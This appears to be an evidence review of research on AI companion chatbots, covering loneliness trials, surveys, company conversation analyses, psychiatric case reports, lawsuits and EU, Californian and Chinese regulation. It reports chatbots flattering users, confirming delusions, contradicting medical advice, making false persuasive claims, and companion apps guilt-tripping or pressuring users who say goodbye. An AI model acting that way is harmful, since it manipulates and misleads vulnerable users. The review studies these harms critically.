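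The short-term benefit is plausible and could matter to someone having a bad evening. The evidence doesn't support telling lonely people that a companion chatbot will make them less lonely in the long run. One trial could settle much of the question by measuring loneliness right after each session and again weeks later, in people assigned to a chatbot, a human partner or an absorbing solitary activity.

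### Friendlier and more agreeable chatbots

The largest trials don't ask whether chatbots help. They compare different chatbots over several weeks, which makes them better suited to questions about design.

Kirk and colleagues measured attachment mainly by asking people each week how sad they were that their conversations had finished. People who used relationship-seeking versions scored 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who used cold ones, and 10 points higher on feeling understood by the AI. By the end they were also nearly 6 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. These differences are probably real, because the researchers preregistered the trial, assigned about 400 people to each version, and similar proportions dropped out of each.

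They are also modest, and sadness at the end of a pleasant month isn't the same as dependence. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose daily access. Guingrich and Graziano describe a smaller five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, in which researchers encouraged people to use chatbots socially. Those people grew more attached to the chatbots but not more dependent on them.

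Kirk and her colleagues tried to measure something closer to dependence by looking for people who wanted the AI more over time while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. They found it in 23% of participants, but they classified people only by the direction of each trend, however slight. If both trends had gone up or down at random, about a quarter of people would have shown this pattern.

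The comparison between versions is more informative because people were randomly assigned to them. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a cold one, one extra person would show the pattern. The estimate was one in 11 when they compared relationship-seeking models discussing emotional subjects with cold models discussing politics. But the evidence for the one-in-23 estimate is thin. Its p-value was 0.025 in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, and would be about 0.05 in a standard two-sided test.

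Assigning people to emotional conversations instead of political ones also made them rely on the AI more, by almost 9 points. After a month, their emotional health was slightly worse than that of people who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The trial had no randomised group without daily AI use, so we can't tell whether emotional conversations did a little harm or political ones did a little good.

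Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, extended research on flattering chatbots from single conversations to a three-week period. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to discuss personal dilemmas with an agreeable AI, a neutral one or a challenging one, or to use no AI for the study. Each participant in the AI groups had 12 conversations.

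Compared with the neutral AI, the agreeable one narrowed the gap between people's inclination to ask the AI for advice and their inclination to ask friends and family (d = 0.19). It also left people a little less satisfied with their real social lives (5.5 versus 5.7 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20). They did not spend less time with other people. On the other three main outcomes, they did not feel less understood by others, become less humble about their opinions or see themselves as better than average.

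The fall in satisfaction is the most worrying result, but the researchers had preregistered it as exploratory, so it needs a trial with it as the main prediction. The topics also made flattery unusually likely to do harm, because the researchers had chosen situations in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The difference in satisfaction was between two AIs, so the agreeable one may have lowered it or the neutral one may have raised it. Comparing both with the group that used no AI would help to show which happened.

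Ibrahim and colleagues think people became less satisfied because they felt almost as understood by the AI as by their friends. This explanation has the same weakness as the one in the Replika trial, because the researchers assigned the kind of AI but only measured how understood people felt. The trial is better evidence that agreeableness has effects over several weeks than it is for any explanation of those effects.

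### Taking AI away

All these trials asked people to add a few minutes of conversation to their day, which becomes a less natural test as more people use AI anyway. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead paid 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it for work and practical tasks, to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked for messages sent to ChatGPT from other devices.

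Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). People in the two-week group also reported seeing more people in person and having more social support. Some said they had asked family or colleagues for help they would normally have got from ChatGPT. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. Their mood and general well-being didn't change detectably.

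The one-day group is a useful control because both groups contain people willing to give up AI for money. But everyone knew how long they had been asked to abstain, and people who have just gone two weeks without AI may look for benefits. The two-week group also stood to earn $80 for abstaining, compared with less than $6 for the one-day group. Social contact was self-reported, so these differences could have biased that measure too.

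Dropout was also uneven. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. For dropout to cancel the effect, the people missing from the one-day group would need to have ended up about 0.4 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed, according to a rough calculation that assumes the people missing from the two-week group resembled those who stayed. That's a large gap, and the researchers got similar results when they adjusted for dropout, so uneven dropout is probably not the whole explanation.

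Chance is harder to rule out, because the researchers planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.3 and found one of 0.1, with a confidence interval that nearly reaches zero. A larger trial should try to replicate the result before anyone bases policy on it. Adding a control group that gives up something else for two weeks, such as online video, would help show whether the benefit comes from giving up AI in particular or just from having fewer things to do on a screen.

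Zhao and colleagues found no relationship between how much people used ChatGPT each day and how much they benefited from stopping, although people who had held an account for longer did benefit more. If time spent with AI makes people lonely, the heaviest users should have benefited most. The result doesn't refute that idea, because participants estimated their own daily use, probably not very accurately, and all of them used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. But it doesn't support reading the MIT and OpenAI correlation as causal.

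### People who would have chosen the chatbot

Random assignment prevents self-selection, but its drawback is that most of the people assigned to a chatbot wouldn't have sought one out. In two other experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes.

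People who had chosen the AI and got it rated the conversation better than people who talked to a human did, but those who had wanted a human and got the AI mostly didn't. An automated check found no difference in how much empathy the AI had expressed to the two groups, so the difference in ratings seems to come from the people rather than from the AI's replies. A trial that averages over both groups could therefore miss a benefit or harm to people who want a chatbot.

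Preferences also shifted, with 70% of people who had talked to the AI saying they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. The researchers asked straight after a single short conversation, and the human was a stranger, so the figures are weak evidence about whether people would give up talking to their friends.

Researchers could recruit people who are about to download a companion app and ask a random half to wait a month. Everyone in the trial would have chosen the chatbot, so the comparison would show how it affects the people who use it. The waiting group might feel frustrated or use a different app, and researchers would have to check for both. But the participants would be much more like the people whose attachment worries regulators than people with no interest in a companion who are paid to chat with one for ten minutes a day.

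## Surveys, usage records and case reports of attachment

The trials mostly recruited people who hadn't gone looking for a chatbot companion. Researchers study people who did through surveys, AI companies' conversation records, and reports from doctors and courts. These sources cover the heavy and unusual use that worries regulators, but they don't involve random assignment. They can show that some people are strongly attached to chatbots, but are much weaker evidence of how many people are or whether the attachment harms them.

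### How many teenagers have used a companion?

The most quoted figure, that 72% of American teenagers have used an AI companion, comes from a survey of 1,060 teens aged 13 to 17 in Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025). The survey described companions as digital friends or characters, such as Character.AI or Replika. But it said ChatGPT or Claude could also count if used as companions, and it gave chatting about your day as an example of such use, so a teenager who once told ChatGPT about a bad day could fairly have answered yes.

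*One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot* (Alyson Klein, 2025) reports that Michael Robb, who leads research at Common Sense Media, similarly wondered whether some teens had confused companions with ordinary chatbots, though he thought the true number was still large. The sample also combined 719 teens from a panel built by probability sampling with 341 from one that wasn't, according to EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025). Weighting can correct for the second group's age or sex, but probably not for any unusual fondness for being online.

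News reports stated the claim even less precisely. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reported that 72% of teens "use AI for companionship", but that figure includes every teen who had ever used an AI companion, and about a third of those users gave entertainment as a reason.

Surveys with narrower questions give much lower figures. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, Pew Research Center asked 1,458 teens in autumn 2025 about emotional support or advice. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites a survey by The Rithm Project on "personal and relational support". Aquilina's *Digital Echo Chambers* (2026) cites a survey in which almost 11,000 teenagers were asked about mental health support. For Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), researchers asked 1,204 children whether they had discussed feelings or personal problems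 with AI.

| What they had done | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ever used an AI companion, including ChatGPT used as one | US, 13 to 17 | 72% |
| Discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | US, 9 to 17 | about 32% |
| Used chatbots for mental health support | Nationwide survey, 13 to 17 | 25% |
| Used AI for personal and relational support | US teens | 18% |
| Used chatbots for emotional support or advice | US, 13 to 17 | 12% |

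(The 32% is my conversion of a published figure, 37% of the children who use AI, into a share of all children.)

Pew Research Center's margin of error is 3.3 points, so chance can't explain a gap between 12% and 72%. The dates and age groups differ a little, but most of the gap probably comes from the wording. The lower figures are more relevant to a regulator worried about emotional reliance. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship.

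None of these questions measures dependence. The 2026 Common Sense survey came closer. About 20% of children who use AI said a month without it would be very or somewhat hard, rising to 42% among daily users. But 85% of the children who use AI use it for schoolwork, and a child who would miss its help with essays isn't necessarily attached to it.

### Surveys of people who use companions

Studies of attachment often recruit people who already use AI companions, so their samples are self-selected. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) recruited from Reddit communities that discuss AI companions, and it acknowledges that its sample probably over-represents people who are already invested in the technology and happy to talk about it. The sample won't include people who got bored after a week or who deleted the app after a bad experience, so it could make companions look either better or worse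 than they are.

Most of these surveys also question people only once, so when they link AI use with loneliness, either could be causing the other. In the 2026 Common Sense survey, 54% of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. The researchers point out that lonely children may be turning to AI for support, or that relying on AI may be displacing healthier ways of coping.

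The correlation between AI use and loneliness doesn't always run in the same direction. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, China, found that people who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't, but that users who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier. Perhaps companionship reduces loneliness and dependence increases it, but older people who are comfortable with chatbots may also be less lonely because they are healthier or see more of their families.

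### Does loneliness come first?

Surveying the same people repeatedly can at least establish the order of events. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people took part and 979 completed all four surveys. In each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had used chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

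People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. But isolation was measured with a single question. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, while chatbot use no longer predicted feeling more disconnected.

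The evidence that loneliness comes before chatbot use is therefore firmer, because it appears with both measures. The evidence that chatbot use comes before loneliness depends on the measure. Dunn's explanation, reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that a sense of social connection is a stable trait that chatbots would be slow to change. That's reasonable, but someone could have explained the opposite results just as reasonably. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) nevertheless claimed in its headline that talking to a chatbot "will just make you lonelier".

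Even if one change clearly came before the other, that wouldn't prove it was the cause, because something else could have caused both. Folk and Dunn checked for sudden events such as break-ups and house moves, but a slowly deepening depression is harder to rule out.

Researchers can reduce this problem by separating lasting differences between people from changes within each person. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reports an attempt to do this with three rounds of surveys, but the model did not converge, meaning that the software could not find a stable solution. In a simpler model, feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness later, but it also predicted more social anxiety, which in turn predicted more loneliness.

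Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, for about a year. They surveyed 1,182 people at the start and 439 at the end. Their subtitle announces that "sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being", but heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later. The researchers found only an indirect link:

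(use at the start → use a year later) × (use a year later → well-being a year later) ≈ −0.03

This effect is tiny. A person one standard deviation above average in intensity of chatbot use would be expected to end up 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being. The three indirect links that Zhang and colleagues highlight are only just significant, with p-values of 0.025, 0.037 and 0.048. The second arrow also joins two answers from the same survey, so it has the same weakness as the indirect effect in the Replika trial.

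The same applies to the paper's explanation that time with chatbots replaces time with other people. By the end, 63% of the original participants were missing, so we also can't tell whether those who left fared better or worse than those who stayed.

### What companies find in their records

AI companies can study whether people confide in a chatbot by analysing the conversations they hold, instead of asking users. Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did this in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which covered more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. They used classifiers, which in this study were prompts for a language model to answer a question about each conversation, such as whether the chatbot had called the user "honey" or whether the user seemed lonely.

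The researchers concentrated on people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode on at least one day. Even among about 6,000 of these users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide these people almost completely. Most users didn't have emotional conversations more often over time, but a small group did. The researchers couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or something else in those people's lives caused the increase.

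Other company figures differ widely, mainly because the companies were counting different things.

| What the classifier looked for | Counted as a share of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional or personal conversations with Claude, April 2025 | conversations | 2.9% |
| Companionship or roleplay with Claude, April 2025 | conversations | under 0.5% |
| Requests to Claude for personal guidance, March and April 2026 | conversations, one per user | about 6% |
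| Severe vulnerability in Claude users, December 2025 | conversations | about 0.3% |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT, October 2025 | weekly users | 0.15% |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT, October 2025 | messages | 0.03% |

The 2.9% comes from Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), an analysis of about 4.5 million conversations. That figure includes coaching, counselling, relationship advice and roleplay, but not writing stories. The 6% comes from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which counted anyone asking what they should do in their own life, including about money and careers. Because the two figures count different things, they don't show a doubling in a year.

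Small classification errors can also matter a lot when the behaviour is rare. In the study's *Appendix* (2025), Anthropic reports that Claude and human raters agreed on the type of conversation 84.3% of the time in a check of 100 conversations. This sample is too small to show whether the classifier wrongly labels 1% of ordinary conversations as emotional, but an error of that size would account for about a third of the 2.9% of conversations classified as emotional.

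The problem is worse for the figures in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users showed possible signs of heightened attachment, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose that 1 user in 1,000 is really attached, and that a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 900 correctly and 999 wrongly, so more than half of the flags would be false alarms. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing its measurements to tests for rare diseases.

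ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at around that time, so if the estimates are roughly right, 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people. But many people have suicidal thoughts or psychotic symptoms without ever using a chatbot, so we can't tell from the figures how many of these crises ChatGPT caused or prevented.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined a sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations and rated 0.076% as having severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. That category includes conversations in which Claude confirmed a delusional belief and ones in which it merely made something up, so the figure isn't a rate of delusions. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it.

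Sharma and colleagues say the true rate is probably higher, since people who act on bad advice may never return to mention it. That is reasonable, but false alarms could also make the estimate too high. Their main validation counted the classifier and a human as agreeing if their ratings were within one step on a four-step scale. A classifier rating of "severe" therefore counted as agreement when the human had chosen "moderate", so the validation is a weak test of how common severe cases are.

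Among conversations that users had rated, those flagged as potentially distorting got more approval than average, and this result doesn't depend on knowing exactly how common such conversations are. A company that monitors only customer satisfaction could therefore miss this kind of harm, or even reward it.

In all of this research, the company decides what to count, when to count it and whether to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic have released many of their prompts, so outsiders can test the classifiers on other conversations, but not on the original ones. There are good privacy reasons for that, but it leaves the public dependent on the companies for updates. Platformer, a technology newsletter, responded to OpenAI's figures by asking for new ones within a year. Apps built for companionship are an even bigger gap in the evidence, because attachment is likely to be most common there and Anthropic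 warns that its results may not apply to them.

### Saying goodbye, and losing a model

Outsiders can test a companion app by posing as a user. For part of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had a GPT model play a person who chatted on apps including Replika, Talkie, PolyBuzz and Character.AI and then said goodbye. They sorted the apps' replies into six manipulative tactics, such as implying that being abandoned would hurt the chatbot, or asking questions to pressure the user into replying.

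This is direct evidence of what the apps did, and researchers could collect it without the companies' permission. But two of the researchers judged which replies were manipulative, and another team might classify some of them differently. A simulated user also can't feel guilty, so researchers have to test these replies on people to learn whether they have an effect. Even then, someone might stay because they were curious or annoyed rather than attached.

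When a company changes or withdraws a chatbot, users reveal attachments they might not otherwise mention, as they did in the protests over GPT-4o. Phang and colleagues had already asked about such changes in a November 2024 survey of 4,076 ChatGPT users. Heavy voice users reported slightly more distress than others when the model's voice or personality changed. But the survey was an optional pop-up on ChatGPT's website, and voice mode was at first available only on phones, so many voice users probably never saw the survey.

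Distress at losing a chatbot doesn't show whether it was good or bad for someone. People also grieve for good friends, but participants in the trial that paid people to give up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely, even though some of them may well have missed it.

A withdrawal could still be very useful to researchers because users don't choose the date. A company could survey people's loneliness and mood before announcing a shutdown and for several months afterwards, then compare users of the withdrawn model with similar users of another one. Posts collected after the protests have started are much less informative because there is no record of how those people felt before.

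### What a case report can show

Psychiatrists have begun to publish detailed reports of patients whose delusions involved a chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. In excerpts from his conversations, a chatbot appears to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. The report is good evidence that a chatbot can do this, but as the title indicates, the doctors attributed his psychosis to drugs.

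*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. Doctors diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication before he began spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. The chatbot therefore can't have caused his illness, though it might have made the illness harder to treat.

Aquilina describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London hospital unable to sleep, confused, and convinced of her own importance. Her parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot, starting three months earlier. When she had asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. The chatbot use came before the crisis in this case, but she had also had cold symptoms for a week and a low fever, and doctors investigated extensively for a physical illness. The messaging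 could also have been an early sign of psychosis rather than a cause of it.

The content of a delusion is a poor guide to its cause. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* points out that people with psychosis have worked the technology of the day into their delusions for more than a century. A patient in 2026 who believes that ChatGPT has chosen him might have believed the same of a radio station in 1950. Unlike a radio, though, ChatGPT can answer him. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a chatbot's flattery and false statements combine with a person's existing vulnerability to feed a delusion. They call this mechanism provisional, which seems right.

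Collecting more case reports doesn't show how common such cases are, because doctors are more likely to write up striking cases than dull ones. They don't publish reports about patients whose chatbots advised them to see a doctor. Collections can also overstate the amount of evidence. The table of cases in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* includes two entries that are not patients, an expert letter ("Case 21") and a review of other research ("Case 22").

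### Allegations in court

Lawsuits have drawn far more attention than medical reports, and have already prompted new laws. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother in Florida sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself, alleging that its chatbots had contributed to his death. In May 2025, the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. At that stage, an American court assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so the judge did not decide whether a chatbot caused the boy's death.

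A lawsuit reported by Education Week in 2026 alleges that a 13-year-old using a school laptop received harmful responses about her mental health from Google's Gemini. This too remains an allegation until a court has tested the evidence. A settlement wouldn't change that, because companies can settle to avoid legal costs or bad publicity. Even a verdict against a company would show only that the evidence met a legal standard in one case, not how much chatbots raise the risk of suicide.

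In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI acknowledged that its systems had sometimes not behaved as intended in sensitive situations, and listed long conversations among the things it needed to improve. This is an admission about how ChatGPT behaved, and it doesn't establish what happened to any particular user as a result.

Court cases can still produce useful evidence, because lawyers can obtain complete chat logs and internal company documents that researchers would not otherwise see. A log can show exactly what a chatbot wrote to someone in crisis and whether the company's safeguards worked.

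### The arithmetic of rare harm

It is tempting to answer these cases by pointing out that the trials found no such disasters. But the trials were far too small to find them. Suppose that none of the 981 people who completed the MIT and OpenAI trial had suffered a psychotic episode. The highest true rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no cases is the p that solves:

(1 − p)⁹⁸¹ = 0.05

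This gives a p of about 0.003, or 0.3%. A shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of participants. A trial of this size could therefore find no cases even if the event affected 3 in 1,000 users, a rate that would be catastrophic for a popular product.

If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the trial of 981 people would have a better than 90% chance of containing no cases. Among a billion users, the same rate would mean 100,000 cases.

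Dropout makes a finding of no harm even less reassuring. Phang and colleagues report that the trial recruited 2,539 people, so more than 1,500 didn't complete it. Most of them probably got bored, but someone in a mental health crisis is unlikely to keep filling in daily questionnaires.

A much larger trial wouldn't easily solve the problem. If an event normally happens to 1 person in 10,000 and chatbots double the risk, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. They would also have to justify exposing people to a chatbot they suspected of causing psychosis.

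The same arithmetic is a reason for caution about the case reports. Suppose that 2 people in 10,000 have a first psychotic episode each year for reasons unrelated to AI. Among a billion chatbot users, that would be 200,000 people a year, or nearly 4,000 a week. Many of them would have talked to a chatbot shortly beforehand, and some would have talked to it about their delusions. We should therefore expect alarming cases to keep appearing even if chatbots were harmless. We can't tell from the cases published so far whether there are more than we would expect by chance.

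### What monitoring could add

Monitoring could help because companies have far more users than trials have participants. An event affecting 1 user in 10,000 would occur about 10,000 times among 100 million users. Companies can also observe the small group of very heavy users, who would be hard to recruit for a trial, and it would be wrong for a trial to induce such heavy use.

The figures are useful only if a company counts the same way over time. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with its past ones because its methods keep improving. It could address this by running the old and new classifiers on the same sample of conversations whenever it updates the classifier, and by publishing how often clinicians agree with the flags.

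Chat records also stop when the user stops typing, so they rarely show whether someone ended up in hospital. Independent researchers could instead start with people already diagnosed, using a case-control study, the usual design for rare illnesses. They might ask 500 people with newly diagnosed psychosis, and 500 similar people without it, for permission to examine their chat histories. Message dates would show whether heavy use began before the first symptoms, which patients and their families may misremember. Even if it did, early symptoms that nobody noticed could have caused the heavy use.

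Model updates could help researchers avoid that last problem, because their release dates don't depend on any user's health. If crises jumped among a company's users soon after it released a more flattering model, with no similar jump among people using other models, that would be much better evidence of harm than any number of individual cases. The company could get even stronger evidence by releasing the update to a randomly chosen half of its users first. Phang and colleagues argue that people should have to opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being. This would make the groups smaller and less typical, but they could still be hundreds of times larger than those in any trial so far.

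## What laws and company safety policies rest on

Governments and AI companies have acted without waiting for larger trials or better monitoring. The European Union has banned some manipulative AI systems, California and China regulate companion chatbots, and the biggest AI companies have had to decide whether manipulation counts as a severe risk. Some of these rules can do good only if a particular psychological effect exists, while others would make sense even without that effect because they forbid conduct such as lying, which most people object to whether or not it works.

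### The EU's ban on hidden influence

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as Inside Privacy quotes it, prohibits AI that deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on how it interprets the ban.

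As the law firm Arthur Cox explains, the guidelines say the ban applies only when several conditions are all met. The system must use one of the listed techniques. It must aim to materially change someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The resulting decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

The Act's explanatory text argues that hidden stimuli can undermine free choice and suggests that virtual reality and brain-machine interfaces could make this easier, but it offers no experimental evidence.

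### What subliminal messages can do

A subliminal message is too brief or faint to notice, whereas in most social priming, people can see the cue but supposedly don't notice its influence.

Much of the public fear of subliminal advertising goes back to 1957, when James Vicary, an American market researcher, claimed to have flashed "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen. He said popcorn sales had risen by more than half and Coca-Cola sales by 18%. In 1962 he admitted that he had collected too little data to mean anything.

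Researchers have since tested subliminal messages properly. In 1991, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues gave volunteers commercial audiotapes with hidden messages that were supposed to improve either memory or self-esteem. They secretly swapped the labels on some tapes, so that a person who thought they had a memory tape might really have a self-esteem one. This let them separate the effect of the messages from the effect of the volunteers' expectations. After a month of listening, the hidden messages had made no difference, but more than a third of the volunteers believed they had improved in the way the label described.

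Johan Karremans and colleagues got a more positive result in 2006. They flashed the brand name of an iced tea too quickly for people to see, then offered them a choice of drinks. Thirsty people became more likely to choose the tea, while the name had little influence on people who weren't thirsty. The larger of the two experiments had only about 100 participants. Even if the result is right, it only shows an influence on which drink thirsty people choose almost immediately afterwards.

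In 1996, Charles Trappey pooled 23 studies of subliminal advertising and consumer choice and found an average correlation of about 0.06. This corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.12, which is so small that an experiment would need nearly 1,100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Words that people can't consciously see can briefly affect how fast they respond to related words, so subliminal perception is real. But none of these studies comes close to showing that a hidden message can push someone into a seriously harmful decision.

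### Would the ban stand without subliminal effects?

Article 5 of the EU AI Act lists subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques as alternatives, so if legislators deleted the word "subliminal", the Act would still prohibit purposeful manipulation and deception. The evidence for those is much better. In the large persuasion experiments, chatbots changed opinions while making many false claims, and participants mostly failed to notice.

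An argument from autonomy also supports the rule, and it needs no evidence of an effect. A company that hides messages in its product treats its customers as things to be steered, which is wrong even if the messages do nothing, just as a failed fraud is still wrong. I find this a convincing reason to have the rule, but it isn't enough to prove a breach. Because of the condition about significant harm, a company that flashed ineffective messages at its users would probably stay within the law.

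The subliminal part of the ban therefore imposes little burden but is not very useful. Its main danger is that a regulator could search an app for hidden images and overlook a chatbot that invents statistics in its visible replies. Such rules also tend to last. EU broadcasting law, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes, separately prohibits subliminal techniques in advertising, more than 60 years after Vicary's admission.

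The eight-week stealth campaign on basic income is a harder case. People could see the chatbot's arguments but not its instructions, so the technique was deceptive without being subliminal. Because the campaign barely changed opinions, a regulator might be able to prove the deception but still struggle to prove that it was likely to cause anyone significant harm.

### California's reminders

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*. Operators must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it human. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI, and at least every three hours it must remind the child to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human (LegiScan, *Bill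 Text*). An earlier version, described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have required reminders for all users at the start of every conversation and every three hours after that.

The general disclosure rule is a rule against deception. People are entitled to know whether they are talking to a person, regardless of any experimental result.

The repeated reminders need more evidence behind them, because a child who has used a companion app for months already knows that it's an app. The reminders will help only if being told again weakens the child's attachment, or if the interruption gets the child to stop using the app.

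Court cases built much of the support for the law, and the mother who sued Character.AI after her son's death campaigned for it. Such cases are a good reason to worry about what chatbots tell children in a crisis, and to require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, as another part of the law does. But they aren't evidence that reminders work. Character.AI's chats already carried a notice that everything the characters said was made up. One case can't show that such notices never help, but it gives little reason to think that another notice would have been enough.

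Three hours is also a long time. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day, so a three-hour reminder would rarely, if ever, have appeared. The participants were adults with a short daily task, and some teenagers on companion apps surely talk for much longer, but the reminder will still reach only the most extreme users. That may be the right group to target, but the rule does nothing for a lonely child who chats for an hour every night.

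### Do reminders weaken attachment?

None of the trials lasting weeks, by Fang, Kirk, Guingrich, Ibrahim and their colleagues, randomly assigned people to get reminders that they were talking to an AI. The closest evidence comes from Kleinert and colleagues, who studied single conversations and found that labeling the partner as an AI made people feel less close to their partner.

Kleinert's result doesn't show whether reminders work. The label changed what people believed about their partner, but a reminder usually repeats what they already believe, so its effect should be smaller. Kirk's participants knew for the whole month that they were talking to an AI, and those with the friendlier versions still became somewhat more attached. The people who protested at the loss of GPT-4o also knew it was an AI.

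A reminder might still work by bringing a fact to mind at the right moment. A smoker who knows that cigarettes are dangerous may still put one down on seeing the warning. A reminder could also work just by interrupting the conversation, and then "time for a break" would do as well as "I am not human". Or it could backfire, if someone with nobody else to talk to feels worse on being told that their only confidant isn't real, or moves to an app without reminders. These are all guesses that still need to be tested.

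The test would be quite easy. The California law sets only a minimum frequency for reminders, so a company could legally assign consenting users at random to get them every hour or every three hours. With about 1,600 people per group, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations in attachment. A third group could get a message about taking a break that didn't mention AI. Testing whether reminders are better than nothing would also require a group that gets none, which would have to be made up of adults because the law requires reminders for known minors.

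### China's rules on emotional AI

China's Interim Measures on human-like interactive AI took effect on 15 July 2026 and apply to services that provide ongoing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The measures exempt customer service bots, work assistants and educational tools.

Here too, the publicly stated reasons mostly concern harm that has already appeared. 贾 and 龙 (2026), in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, a legal commentary on the draft, cite media reports that extreme incidents made regulation more urgent. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) describes users' emotional dependence as an increasingly prominent risk. This is observational evidence that a problem may exist, but each remedy needs its own evidence, and some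 remedies have much more than others.

| Rule | What has to be true for it to help | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up reminders for users who seem dependent | Reminders reduce dependence | No direct test in the trials lasting weeks |
| No excessive catering to users | Flattery encourages reliance on AI | Randomised: a small effect over three weeks (d = 0.19) |
| No design meant to replace real social contact | Chatbots displace people | Randomised but mixed: giving up AI increased reported contact, but a flattering AI didn't reduce it |
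| No obstructing users who want to leave | Apps do this, and it keeps people talking | Observational: researchers posing as users recorded such replies |
| No virtual partners or relatives for minors | These relationships harm children | Surveys and case reports |

The rule on leaving is perhaps the easiest to defend. If a user asks to exit, the provider must stop promptly and can't prolong the conversation. A person who says goodbye has made a choice, and a company can easily respect it whether or not guilt-tripping makes people stay.

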